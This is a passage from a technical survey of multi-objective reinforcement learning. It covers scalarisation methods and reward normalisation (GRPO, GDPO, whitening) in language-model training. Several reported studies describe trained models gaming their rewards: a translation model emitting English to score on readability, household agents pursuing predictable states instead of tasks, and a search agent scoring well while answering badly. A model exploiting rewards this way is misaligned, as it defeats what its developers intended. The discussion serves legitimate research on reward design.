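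An agent can sometimes alternate between actions instead of choosing randomly. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from D. J. White, an agent has one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a discounted total of (10, 10), while alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating is better on both rewards whenever the discount factor is above one half, but the agent has to remember which action it took last.

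When policies can be randomised, the attainable pairs of values form a convex polygon with deterministic policies at its corners, so the front has no non-convex regions. Grand-Clément proves that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) states the common view that weighted sums cannot recover solutions in non-convex regions of the front. This limitation applies only when policies must be deterministic.

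However, the mixture that beats R maximises the weighted sum only at β = 4/11, where S, Q and all their mixtures have the same total, 70/11 or about 6.36. The mixture is worse than S at any lower weight and worse than Q at any higher weight. So no β makes it the only best policy, and an algorithm that maximises the sum at exactly 4/11 could return S, Q or any mixture of the two. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of these is Pareto-optimal, but each maximises the weighted sum only at β = 0.5.

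Some learning algorithms avoid such ties by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. Park and colleagues show that this bonus rounds off the corners of the upper envelope, so behaviour changes smoothly with β. Suppose the agent makes a single choice among the four policies and receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of that choice. It then picks each policy with a probability proportional to e raised to ten times the policy's total. It chooses Q and S equally often at β = 4/11, and it reaches the mixture with 4/7 on Q at a β of about 0.366. The mixture is sensitive to β, with the share of Q rising from 10% to 90% as β goes from about 0.344 to 0.384.

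### When averages are not enough

Randomising is sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be unethical. Hayes and colleagues give the example of controlling a dam's gates, where a policy with some chance of draining the reservoir onto the town below is unacceptable, however good its other outcomes. Grand-Clément points out that it is hard in practice to explain to doctors that a random number generator made part of the decision. In these cases the mixture isn't available, so R is a real option, but a weighted sum never selects it.

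Even if nobody objects to choosing a policy by chance, the mixture may not provide what the designer wants. Suppose each policy gives exactly its listed values in every run. Then, on average, four runs in seven end with (7, 6) and the other three with (0, 10). The mixture averages (4, 7.71), but no single run produces those values.

A designer might need at least 7 units of the second reward and, subject to that, want as much of the first as possible. If the requirement applies to the long-run average, the best choice is to use Q with probability 3/4 and S otherwise. This averages 5.25 units of the first reward and 7 of the second, whereas R gives only 4 units of the first. If the requirement applies to every run, the mixture fails whenever it picks Q, and R is the best of the four policies.

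Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria that separate these cases. Under the first, the utility of the expected return, the designer averages each reward over many runs and then applies a utility function to the averages. Under the second, the expected utility of the return, the designer applies the utility function to the outcome of each run and then averages the results. In their example, a commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days and early on others, so the average journey matters. A commuter who is fined for each late arrival needs every journey to be on time. The second criterion usually suits patients, since they may have only one chance to choose a treatment.

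For a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. They can disagree for any nonlinear utility, and the second criterion is then harder to optimise because the best next action may depend on the rewards already collected.

Roijers and colleagues conclude that, if the designer's utility depends on expected returns, the whole Pareto front is needed only when the utility is not linear and the designer rules out randomised policies. Otherwise, a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough, because mixing them can produce any other trade-off the designer needs.

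### Objectives that can select R

A designer who wants R, or a particular mixture, can replace the weighted sum with another objective. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a single reward given at each step generally cannot express these objectives, so each requires a more complicated training method.

Chebyshev scalarisation (many authors write "Tchebycheff") starts from an ideal point, which combines the best attainable value of each reward. For the four policies this is (10, 10). The objective is to make the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point as small as possible. With weight λ (lambda) on the first reward, the policy should minimise the larger of

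λ·(10 − V1) and (1−λ)·(10 − V2).

At λ = 1/3, R falls short by 6 on one reward and 3 on the other, and both weighted shortfalls are 2. The largest weighted shortfall is 2.67 for Q, 3.33 for S and 6.67 for P, so R is best because its largest is the smallest. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the best policy is S up to 3/13, then R up to 0.4, then Q up to 10/13, and then P, so each of the four is best for some range of weights.

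Chebyshev scalarisation also resolves the tie between mixtures. At λ = 8/29 (about 0.28), the mixture with 4/7 on Q is the only best policy, because moving either way along the line between S and Q increases one of the two weighted shortfalls. Qiu and colleagues prefer this objective to the weighted sum mainly because it gives this kind of control.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) points out that the two objectives are the extremes of one family. Each member is the p-th root of the sum of the weighted shortfalls, each raised to the power p. With p = 1, minimising this is the same as maximising the weighted sum. As p grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, and in the limit only the largest counts. Setting p = 2 is enough to make R the best policy when λ is between about 0.27 and 0.34.

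A drawback of Chebyshev scalarisation is that the scores of individual steps do not add up to the score of the total reward. Roijers and colleagues give an example with an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights and two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total reaches the ideal point, so its shortfall is zero, but each step scored separately has a shortfall of about 1.5. An agent that learns from experience also does not know in advance the best attainable values, which define the ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for training agents on several objectives, therefore uses a moving estimate of that point.

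The objective also has a kink wherever the largest shortfall switches from one reward to the other, and Murillo-González and colleagues report that this often makes training updates erratic in deep reinforcement learning. They smooth the kink when the two rewards conflict and sharpen it again when they don't. The objective can also select a policy that another policy dominates. Qiu and colleagues describe two actions worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With nearly all the weight on the first reward, the small shortfall on that reward can be the largest for both actions, so they tie even though the second action is better. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum to the objective breaks such ties.

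Among the four policies, the max-min objective selects Q, whose lower value is 6. If mixtures are allowed, it selects Q with probability 10/11 and S otherwise, which gives values of (6.36, 6.36). The upper envelope has the same height, 6.36, at its lowest point, β = 4/11, and Park and colleagues prove that the two numbers always match. Searching for the weight at which the best weighted sum is lowest therefore gives the max-min value. Finding the policy is harder because that weight is often a breakpoint, and in this example S, Q and all their mixtures tie there. Park and colleagues use the entropy bonus to find the policy.

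Unweighted max-min selects only one point on the front. It also compares policies only by their lowest value. In an example from Grand-Clément, policies with values (1, 1) and (1, 2) tie, even though the second dominates the first. Choosing the policy with the highest sum among those that tie fixes this.

A lexicographic objective selects P if V1 comes first and S if V2 does, so without a threshold it reaches only the ends of the front. A threshold lets it select other policies. If V2 comes first but counts only up to 7, for example, R and S tie on V2, and the objective selects R for its higher V1.

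A constrained objective works in nearly the same way. If the designer maximises V1 subject to a required level of V2, the best policy is S for levels above 7, R for levels above 6 and up to 7, and Q for levels above 0 and up to 6. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Feinberg and Shwartz that, if the designer allows mixtures and sets one constraint, some best policy takes at most one random action and is deterministic after that.

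A required level is often easier to discuss than a weight, because it is in the units of the outcome. But the designer has to know roughly what is attainable. No policy would meet a requirement of 11, and a requirement of 7.1 would reduce V1 from 4 to 0 if the agent may not randomise. Lagrange multipliers closely connect constraints to weights, because they act as weights that training adjusts.

These are the choices each objective makes for the four policies:

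| Objective | One deterministic policy | With mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, β = 0.3 | S | S |
| Weighted sum, β = 4/11 | S or Q | Any mixture of S and Q |
| Chebyshev, λ = 1/3 | R | (4.67, 7.33) |
| Max-min | Q | (6.36, 6.36) |
| V1 first, V2 to break ties | P | P |
| V2 at least 7, then the highest V1 | R | (5.25, 7) |

### Max-min in practice

Park and colleagues compared their max-min method with two simpler ones, maximising the plain average of the rewards and applying the minimum at each learning update. In a four-room maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, agents trained with the max-min method collected on average 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second. Agents trained on the plain average collected 0.76 and 2.56, and those trained with the stepwise minimum collected 0.64 and 0.60. The stepwise method learned slowly because the minimum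 stays at zero until the agent has found both types of item, which rarely happens early in training.

The results from this maze are weak evidence against weighted sums. The maze's Pareto front is a single point, so every weighted sum with positive weights has the same best values as max-min. The difference must therefore come from how well the algorithms learned.

A traffic-light experiment is more informative. The agent received a separate penalty for waiting cars on each of four roads, and traffic from the north and south was heavier. The worst-off road scored −1,455 under the max-min method and −2,397 under the plain average. The max-min weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west, while the plain average gave each road 0.25. Much of the unfairness may therefore have come from weighting the roads equally when their traffic was unequal. Park and colleagues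 found a similar gap when they stopped learning the weights in their own method.

### Linear against Chebyshev scalarisation

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarisation in two small multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) environments. Both methods used Q-learning with a separate Q-value for each reward, and differed only in how they combined the Q-values to choose an action. The researchers trained one agent for every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results over ten trials. In the first environment, they also ran Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies at once and needs no weights.

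In the first environment, Deep Sea Treasure Concave, a submarine earns the value of the treasure it reaches and loses one point for each step. More valuable treasures are farther away, and the best route to each of the ten treasures is on the Pareto front. The second environment, Four-Room, has three types of shape to collect. It was too large for Pareto Q-learning, and nobody knows its true front.

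| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure: policies found, out of 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Deep Sea Treasure: hypervolume, out of 801.84 | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 |
| Four-Room: policies found | 12 | 9 | not run |
| Four-Room: hypervolume | 71.38 | 49 | not run |

Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the discovered policies match or beat, measured from a poor reference point. (The text of the paper gives 14 and 11 policies for Four-Room, where its results table has 12 and 9.)

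In Deep Sea Treasure, the weighted sum found only the nearest treasure and the farthest, with discounted values of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). It could not be expected to find more, because the values of the routes in between lie below the straight line joining these two, so no weight makes them best. The two values put the single breakpoint at a treasure weight of about 0.30, and all eleven weights lead to one end or the other. Shah and Jeewa regard repeated solutions as wasted computation, but some repetition is unavoidable because the best policy does not change between breakpoints. Missing the intermediate policies barely lowers the hypervolume, since the two ends alone cover 97% of the region.

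Again, the missing policies matter less if the submarine may randomise. Going to one of the treasures in between yields 6.78 in treasure, with a time penalty of 7.46. If the submarine instead went to the farthest treasure on 33% of its trips and to the nearest on the rest, it would average the same 6.78 in treasure, with a time penalty of only about 3.5.

Chebyshev scalarisation can in principle reach all ten treasures, but it found only one more than the weighted sum. Eleven weights may have been too few, and the way the algorithm chooses actions is another likely cause. It compares the ideal point with Q-values, which count only future rewards, whereas the Chebyshev objective uses total rewards over the whole run. Shah and Jeewa acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy.

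In Four-Room the weighted sum did better on both measures, with a 46% higher hypervolume. Its policies concentrated on red circles but still scored well on the other two types of shape. Most of the Chebyshev policies balanced those other two types, and few scored well on all three. Shah and Jeewa suggest that fewer of the good policies in this environment lie in dents, which would remove the main advantage of Chebyshev scalarisation and leave its drawbacks. Checking this explanation, or counting the policies that both methods missed, would require the true front.

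Results with neural networks are also mixed. *GraphAllocBench* tried several objectives and found a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation the most reliable on highly non-convex fronts. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* found that a weighted sum did better than smoothed Chebyshev on a simulated running robot with two rewards. Its algorithm, which the researchers had developed with weighted sums, reached a hypervolume of 124 million with a weighted sum and 100 million with smoothed Chebyshev.

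## What a weight really multiplies: scale, spread and correlation

The breakpoints in the previous section depended only on how much of one reward the agent gains by switching policies and how much of the other it gives up. β multiplies these differences, so a reward's general level doesn't matter. If a designer added 10 to the comfort reward at every step of a fixed-length run, the policies would rank as before. The range that a reward's formula allows doesn't matter either, unless the agent can move the reward across it.

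### The same two virtues in different units

The equality formula can in principle give any value from 0 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, it gives only 0.4 or 1, while the kindness reward is 0 or 1. A designer who wants both rewards to cover the same range can stretch the first one:

rescaled equality = (equality − 0.4)/0.6.

Equal payoffs now earn 1 and unequal payoffs earn 0. Against a constant defector, cooperating still gains the agent 1−β in kindness, but it now loses β in equality instead of 0.6β. The advantage of cooperating is

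(1−β) − β = 1 − 2β,

which reaches zero at β = 0.5. In the original units the switch came at 0.625. The game and the agent's options are the same as before, and only the units of one reward have changed.

A weight of β in the original units is equivalent to a weight of 0.6β/(1 − 0.4β) in the new ones. The six weights in the study's sweep, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, become 0, 0.13, 0.29, 0.47, 0.71 and 1. In the new units, the weights in the "equal" mixture were five to three in favour of kindness.

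Rescaling equality to cover the full interval in the Volunteer's Dilemma moves the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 as well. The games' thresholds therefore differed because of the units.

Even when two rewards have the same range, the effect of a weight depends on the situation. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, equality still varies between its extremes from round to round, but its average is the same whichever move the agent makes, so the weight on equality has no effect on which move has the higher average total reward.

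A reward's nominal range can be misleading in language-model training too. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026) trained a model to call software tools and gave it a length reward with a weight of 0.3. The reward's formula allows values up to 1, but the researchers capped outputs at 128 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), so outputs that earned any length reward got between 0.61 and about 0.76. Among those outputs, length could change the total by at most 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045, while accuracy, with a weight of 1, could change it by almost 1.

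### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Many developers train language models with an algorithm that rescales rewards automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind *DeepSeek-R1*, handles each prompt as follows:

- The model writes a group of outputs, often between 4 and 16.
- Each reward scores each output, and the trainer adds the weighted scores to get one total per output.
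- The trainer subtracts the group's average total from each total.
- It divides the result by the standard deviation, or spread, of the totals in the group.

The result is the output's advantage:

advantage = (total − group average)/(group spread).

Training then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. If four outputs have totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1 and the spread is 0.82, so the advantages are −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22.

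Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, pointed out that the last step discards information when there are several rewards. Suppose a group has two outputs, each scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the spread is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and the spread both double, so the advantages stay the same. The second group contains an output that earned both rewards, but the model learns no more strongly from it.

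Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), subtracts the average and divides by the spread for each reward separately, and adds the results afterwards:

| Totals of the two outputs | Advantages under GRPO | Sum of separately normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
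| 1 and 1, from different rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the second row, each reward contributes −0.71 to one output and 0.71 to the other. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Any weights multiply the normalised rewards, not the original ones.

Liu and colleagues give another example with three outputs, in which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, although Liu and colleagues say it would give non-zero advantages. Each output's second reward is 1 minus its first, so the two normalised rewards are equal and opposite, and cancel. The same happens in any group where two equally weighted rewards have a constant sum.

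GRPO's loss of information concerns the size of an update and not the order of the outputs. Within a group, GRPO always ranks outputs by their weighted totals. GDPO need not. Suppose that one of four outputs is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and the last is neither:

| Output | Total | GRPO | Separately normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
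| Formatted only (two outputs) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

In *BalCapRL*, a paper on training models to caption images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO cannot distinguish between outputs with equal weighted totals, while separate normalisation can. They count this in favour of separate normalisation. But if a designer means the weights literally, outputs with equal totals are equally good, and giving them different advantages is a mistake.

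### Dividing by the spread changes the weights

In the last example the correct output came out ahead because correctness was rarer than good formatting and so had a smaller spread. Olaleye and colleagues state the general rule. If we treat the averages and spreads as fixed during an update, separate normalisation trains the model on

(w1/σ1)·V1 + (w2/σ2)·V2,

where w1 and w2 are the designer's weights and σ1 and σ2 are the spreads of the two rewards. Under GDPO the spreads differ from prompt to prompt, so the effective weights do too.

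For an all-or-nothing reward that a share q of the outputs earn, the spread is √(q(1−q)). It is largest, at 0.5, when half the outputs succeed, and falls to 0.3 at 90% success and about 0.1 at 99%. A reward that 99% or only 1% of outputs earn therefore counts about five times as much per unit as one that half of them earn. The effect is weaker in small groups. With 16 outputs, the extreme case is a single failure or a single success, which doubles a reward's effective weight compared with an even split. With four outputs, the spread is either 0.50 or 0.58, so the weights barely change.

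Whether this is a distortion or a correction depends on whether anyone chose the original scales deliberately. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), which proposed separate normalisation some months before GDPO, looked at rewards whose scales nobody had chosen. It proves that under GRPO, with uncorrelated rewards, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its own spread divided by the spread of the total. For two rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the total has a spread of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no influence on what the model learns. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

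One test of this used translation from English into Japanese, scored for accuracy and for how easy the Japanese is to read. The readability score varied more. Trained with GRPO, a small Llama model raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. With separate normalisation, the two scores were 0.69 and 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time.

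So normalising each reward separately is a sensible default when the rewards' units are arbitrary, as they usually are for learned scores. But if a designer has set the weights in meaningful units, such as the price of a kilowatt-hour, the weights would no longer reflect that price after normalisation.

Dividing by a small spread also causes problems when the scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the output's true worth plus random error. If several outputs are about equally good, most of the spread is error, and dividing by it produces advantages as large as those from real differences in worth. In that paper's experiments with a learned reward, dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs. Dropping it made little difference with a reliable reward that few outputs earned.

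Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, go the other way and multiply the spreads back in. Their method gives each normalised reward a weight proportional to its chosen weight times its spread. They describe this as favouring rewards with a stronger signal. Writing it out shows something simpler. The spread in the weight cancels the spread in the normalised reward, which leaves

[w1·(r1 − average) + w2·(r2 − average)]/(w1·σ1 + w2·σ2).

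The numerator is the same as GRPO's, so the designer's own weights apply again within each group. The divisor is larger than GRPO's, which makes the updates smaller, unless the rewards are perfectly positively correlated, in which case the two divisors are equal.

### Does separate normalisation help?

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In tool calling, the model received a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, the model was rewarded for the right answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a US competition, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.1% correctly with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, and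 0.2% of its answers were too long with GDPO, compared with 2.1% with GRPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the other mathematics tests. Programming added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. Models trained with the two methods passed about as many tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

Other groups have since run the comparison. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found GDPO about 2% more accurate on average at answering questions about images. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, compared the two on programming with seven rewards. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these tests:

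| Test | GRPO on the summed reward | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5B model | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, AIME, 7B model | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, tool use, 3B model | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics, 4B model | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, programming, 1.5B model | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, programming, 7B model | 47.3 | 48.9 |
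| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calling, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calling, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |

Most of the differences are small and favour GDPO. The exception is the mathematics result from Jiang and colleagues, where GDPO left the model well below the 25.8% that it scored before training. The cause seems to be the rescaling across the batch, or some detail of how they implemented it, rather than separate normalisation, because a version they tested with separate normalisation but no rescaling scored 38.8%. However, Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed without the rescaling, so the two papers' findings about its effect conflict.

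Neither GRPO nor GDPO makes a weight a reliable control. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. It clearly rose only when the length weight reached 0.25. Equivalently, raising β, the share of the total weight on correctness, from 0.5 to 0.67 had almost no effect, and the change appeared at 0.8. They attribute this to difficulty, since staying short is much easier to learn than solving hard problems. Breakpoints would also produce a flat stretch followed by a change.

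### When the weight cancels altogether

In some groups the division by the spread removes the weight completely. Suppose every output in a group earns the same first reward, for instance because every output is wrong. The totals then differ only through (1−β)·r2. Their deviations from the average are proportional to 1−β, and so is their spread, so the factor cancels:

advantage = (1−β)·(r2 − average)/((1−β)·σ2) = (r2 − average)/σ2.

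Any β below 1 gives the same advantages, whether the second reward has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001.

Wang (2026) found in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* that this can ruin training. The agents were language models doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. An agent received 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. Because success was rare, Wang added a shaping reward, a small extra reward meant to guide learning. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next and received λ (lambda) times the improvement in its accuracy. With λ = 0.1, the shaping reward could total at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success, so it looked harmless.

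But early in training the agent often failed every attempt in a group. Most of the differences in reward within the group then came from the prediction reward, and the division enlarged them. The agent learned to seek out situations it could predict, which made success rarer and produced more groups in which every attempt failed. By the end it predicted perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang tried λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs the largest advantages in the failed groups were between about 7 and 9, and the success rate fell to 1% or less.

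Removing only the division by the spread brought the success rate to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for standard training without the prediction reward. When Wang instead kept the division and discarded the groups in which every attempt failed, the rate was 39.6%. Normalising the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution avoided the collapse but reached only 31.2%. These are mostly single runs with an error of several percentage points, so the intermediate results are hard to rank, but the difference between 1% and 50% is far too large to be noise.

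The cancellation is exact only when nothing else varies within the group. Wang's agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions. If λ were low enough, that penalty would supply most of the spread, and the prediction reward would lose its influence. At intermediate values, λ has some effect, but lowering it is a poor safeguard because the designer cannot easily tell how low it needs to be.

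Removing the division can also do harm. When Liu and colleagues removed it in their tool-calling task, the model never learned the format, and 0% of its outputs were correctly formatted. The cancellation may explain this too. Correctness covered a range of 6 points and format only 1. In groups where all the calls were equally wrong, dividing by the spread would have raised differences in format to full size, while without the division they would have stayed small. If so, the same mechanism can amplify a small reward whether or not the designers want it to stay small. Nobody appears to have tested this.

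### What correlation does to a sum

Even rewards with a product range can be correlated in the sampled outputs, and under GRPO this affects the size of the updates. The variance of a sum, which is its spread squared, is

σ1² + σ2² + 2ρ·σ1·σ2,

where ρ (rho) is the correlation and each σ includes the reward's weight. If both spreads are 1 and ρ = 0.6, the total has a spread of 1.79. If ρ = −0.6, it has a spread of 0.89. An output whose total is one point above average gets an advantage of 0.56 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. Hu and colleagues, who draw attention to this, also note that it leaves the ratio of the weights alone, because both rewards share one divisor.

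The paper's own method keeps the weighted total but replaces the divisor with one that depends only on the correlations, so a reward with a large scale cannot dominate the divisor. Across four programming benchmarks, the method beat GRPO at every model size, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Both methods make the same trade-off between the rewards within each group, so the gains must come from how strongly the model learns from each prompt.

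Olaleye and colleagues argue that correlation also changes what the weights themselves do. Take two rewards, A1 and A2, normalised so that each has a spread of 1. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. The covariance of the weighted sum with the first reward is

Cov(w1·A1 + w2·A2, A1) = w1 + ρ·w2,

and with the second it is w2 + ρ·w1. For any number of rewards, these covariances form the vector Σw, where Σ is the table of correlations and w the list of weights. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, they are

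1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 and 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1.

The designer gave the first reward twice the weight of the second, but the total follows the two almost equally. Does this need correcting? Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three things that a designer might want a weight to fix. For two rewards with equal spreads, they lead to different multipliers:

| What the weights of 1 and 0.5 should fix | Multiplier on A1 | Multiplier on A2 |
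|---|---|---|
| The worth of each reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| The weight on each reward's uncorrelated counterpart | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| The covariance of the total with each reward | 1.09 | −0.16 |

If a weight is meant to express how much a reward is worth, it doesn't need correcting for correlation. Raising the second reward by one unit while the first stays fixed adds 0.5 to the total at any correlation. The covariance of 1.1 arises because outputs that do well on the first reward tend to do well on the second, not because the designer gave the second reward extra weight. Weights have the same meaning in the theorems of Harsanyi and of Skalse and Abate, where only the average of each reward matters.

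Olaleye and colleagues adopt the second reading. They find it intuitive that a weight of 0.3 on length should not gain influence just because length rises with accuracy. Their method first applies a transformation called whitening, which replaces the rewards with uncorrelated quantities that each stay as close as possible to one original. At a correlation of 0.6 these are

z1 = 1.19·A1 − 0.40·A2 and z2 = 1.19·A2 − 0.40·A1.

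The method then adds them with the designer's weights, and 1·z1 + 0.5·z2 works out to 0.99·A1 + 0.20·A2.

This reading is most plausible when two rewards partly measure the same thing and the designer has not allowed for it. For example, adding two learned scores for helpfulness would count whatever they share twice. But the designer could fix that by merging the scores or lowering a weight, and would then know how much each reward counts. Whitening instead sets how much each reward counts from the correlations between rewards on the model's current outputs, which change as the model learns.

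The third reading requires a negative multiplier even in this mild example, so the model would lose reward for improving on the second goal alone. Olaleye and colleagues mention this reading but do not pursue it.

### Whitening in practice, and how it can reverse a reward

Olaleye and colleagues compared whitening with GDPO and GRPO on tool calling. They measured the average weighted reward over the whole of training, and then the accuracy of the finished model on 500 new prompts:

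| Rewards | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| Two | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| Three | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| Four | Accuracy on new prompts | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

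With three and four rewards, whitening earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten pairs of runs. The model was no more accurate on new prompts, and with four rewards it was less accurate, though that result comes from only two runs. The method also normalises each reward across the batch instead of within each group. A control without whitening could have separated the effects of these two changes, but the researchers ran it only with two rewards. They do not recommend the method as a way to improve accuracy.

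A more serious problem is that the multiplier on a reward can become negative. With weights a and b, where a is larger, the multiplier on the lighter reward is

(a + b)/(2√(1+ρ)) − (a − b)/(2√(1−ρ)).

As ρ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit. Setting the two terms equal, squaring and rearranging shows that the multiplier is negative exactly when

ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²).

| Lighter weight, if the heavier is 1 | Correlation above which whitening reverses the lighter reward |
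|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |

The smaller a reward's weight, the more easily whitening turns it into a penalty. If equality had half the weight of kindness, whitening would turn equality into a penalty once the correlation between the two exceeded 0.80. For an agent that cooperates half the time, this happens when the opponent cooperates more than 90% of the time.

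Olaleye and colleagues saw a reversal when they trained a model on school mathematics problems, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on using the requested format. An answer earned the format reward only if it was also correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 at the start. At that correlation, the multipliers are 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores higher than one in the right format. Over 500 steps, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards rose to 0.86.

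The method's slow estimate of the correlation made matters worse. As the model stopped using the format, the true correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50, below the reversal threshold of 0.55. But the method's estimate, averaged over many past batches, was still above the threshold, so training kept penalising a format that it should by then have rewarded.

In the tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, some estimated correlations also came close to 1, yet no run collapsed. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that the model could change little there, since length could vary only between 0.61 and 0.76 once an output had earned the reward. In the mathematics task, the model could drop the format entirely without losing any correct answers. They warn that the reward with the smaller weight could also be a safety reward, and advise against whitening a safety reward unless the designer prevents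 its multiplier from becoming negative.

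## When one reward can buy off the other

A weighted sum lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another, even when every weight is exactly what the designer intended. This is usually called compensation.

Suppose a language model answers questions using a search tool. It earns 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.4 for each of three behaviours: searching before it answers, basing the answer on the text it found, and keeping to the requested format. A wrong answer with all three behaviours earns 1.2, which is more than the 1.0 for a correct answer with none of them.

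Lowering the behaviour weights to 0.3 puts these two answers in the right order, since the wrong one then earns 0.9. But outcomes in training are rarely certain. On a hard question, the model might be able to show all three behaviours every time, for an expected reward of 0.9, or neglect them and work on the answer, with a 40% chance of getting it right and an expected reward of 0.4. If the behaviours are worth b in total, they earn more than working on the answer whenever the chance of success is below b. To prevent this on questions that the model gets right 5% of the time, b would have to be below 0.05, and the behaviours would then hardly affect the reward, even on easy questions.

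If the model can earn both rewards, compensation does no harm, because a correct answer with all three behaviours has the highest total, 2.2. Compensation does harm when the behaviours compete with correctness, or when the model learns them so much sooner that it never learns the harder task of answering correctly.

### A search agent that scored well and answered badly

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this happening to a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its main reward was F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The sum also included a bonus for answers whose words appeared in the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, for repetitive searches and for malformed tool calls. The bonus and penalties applied whether or not the answer was right.

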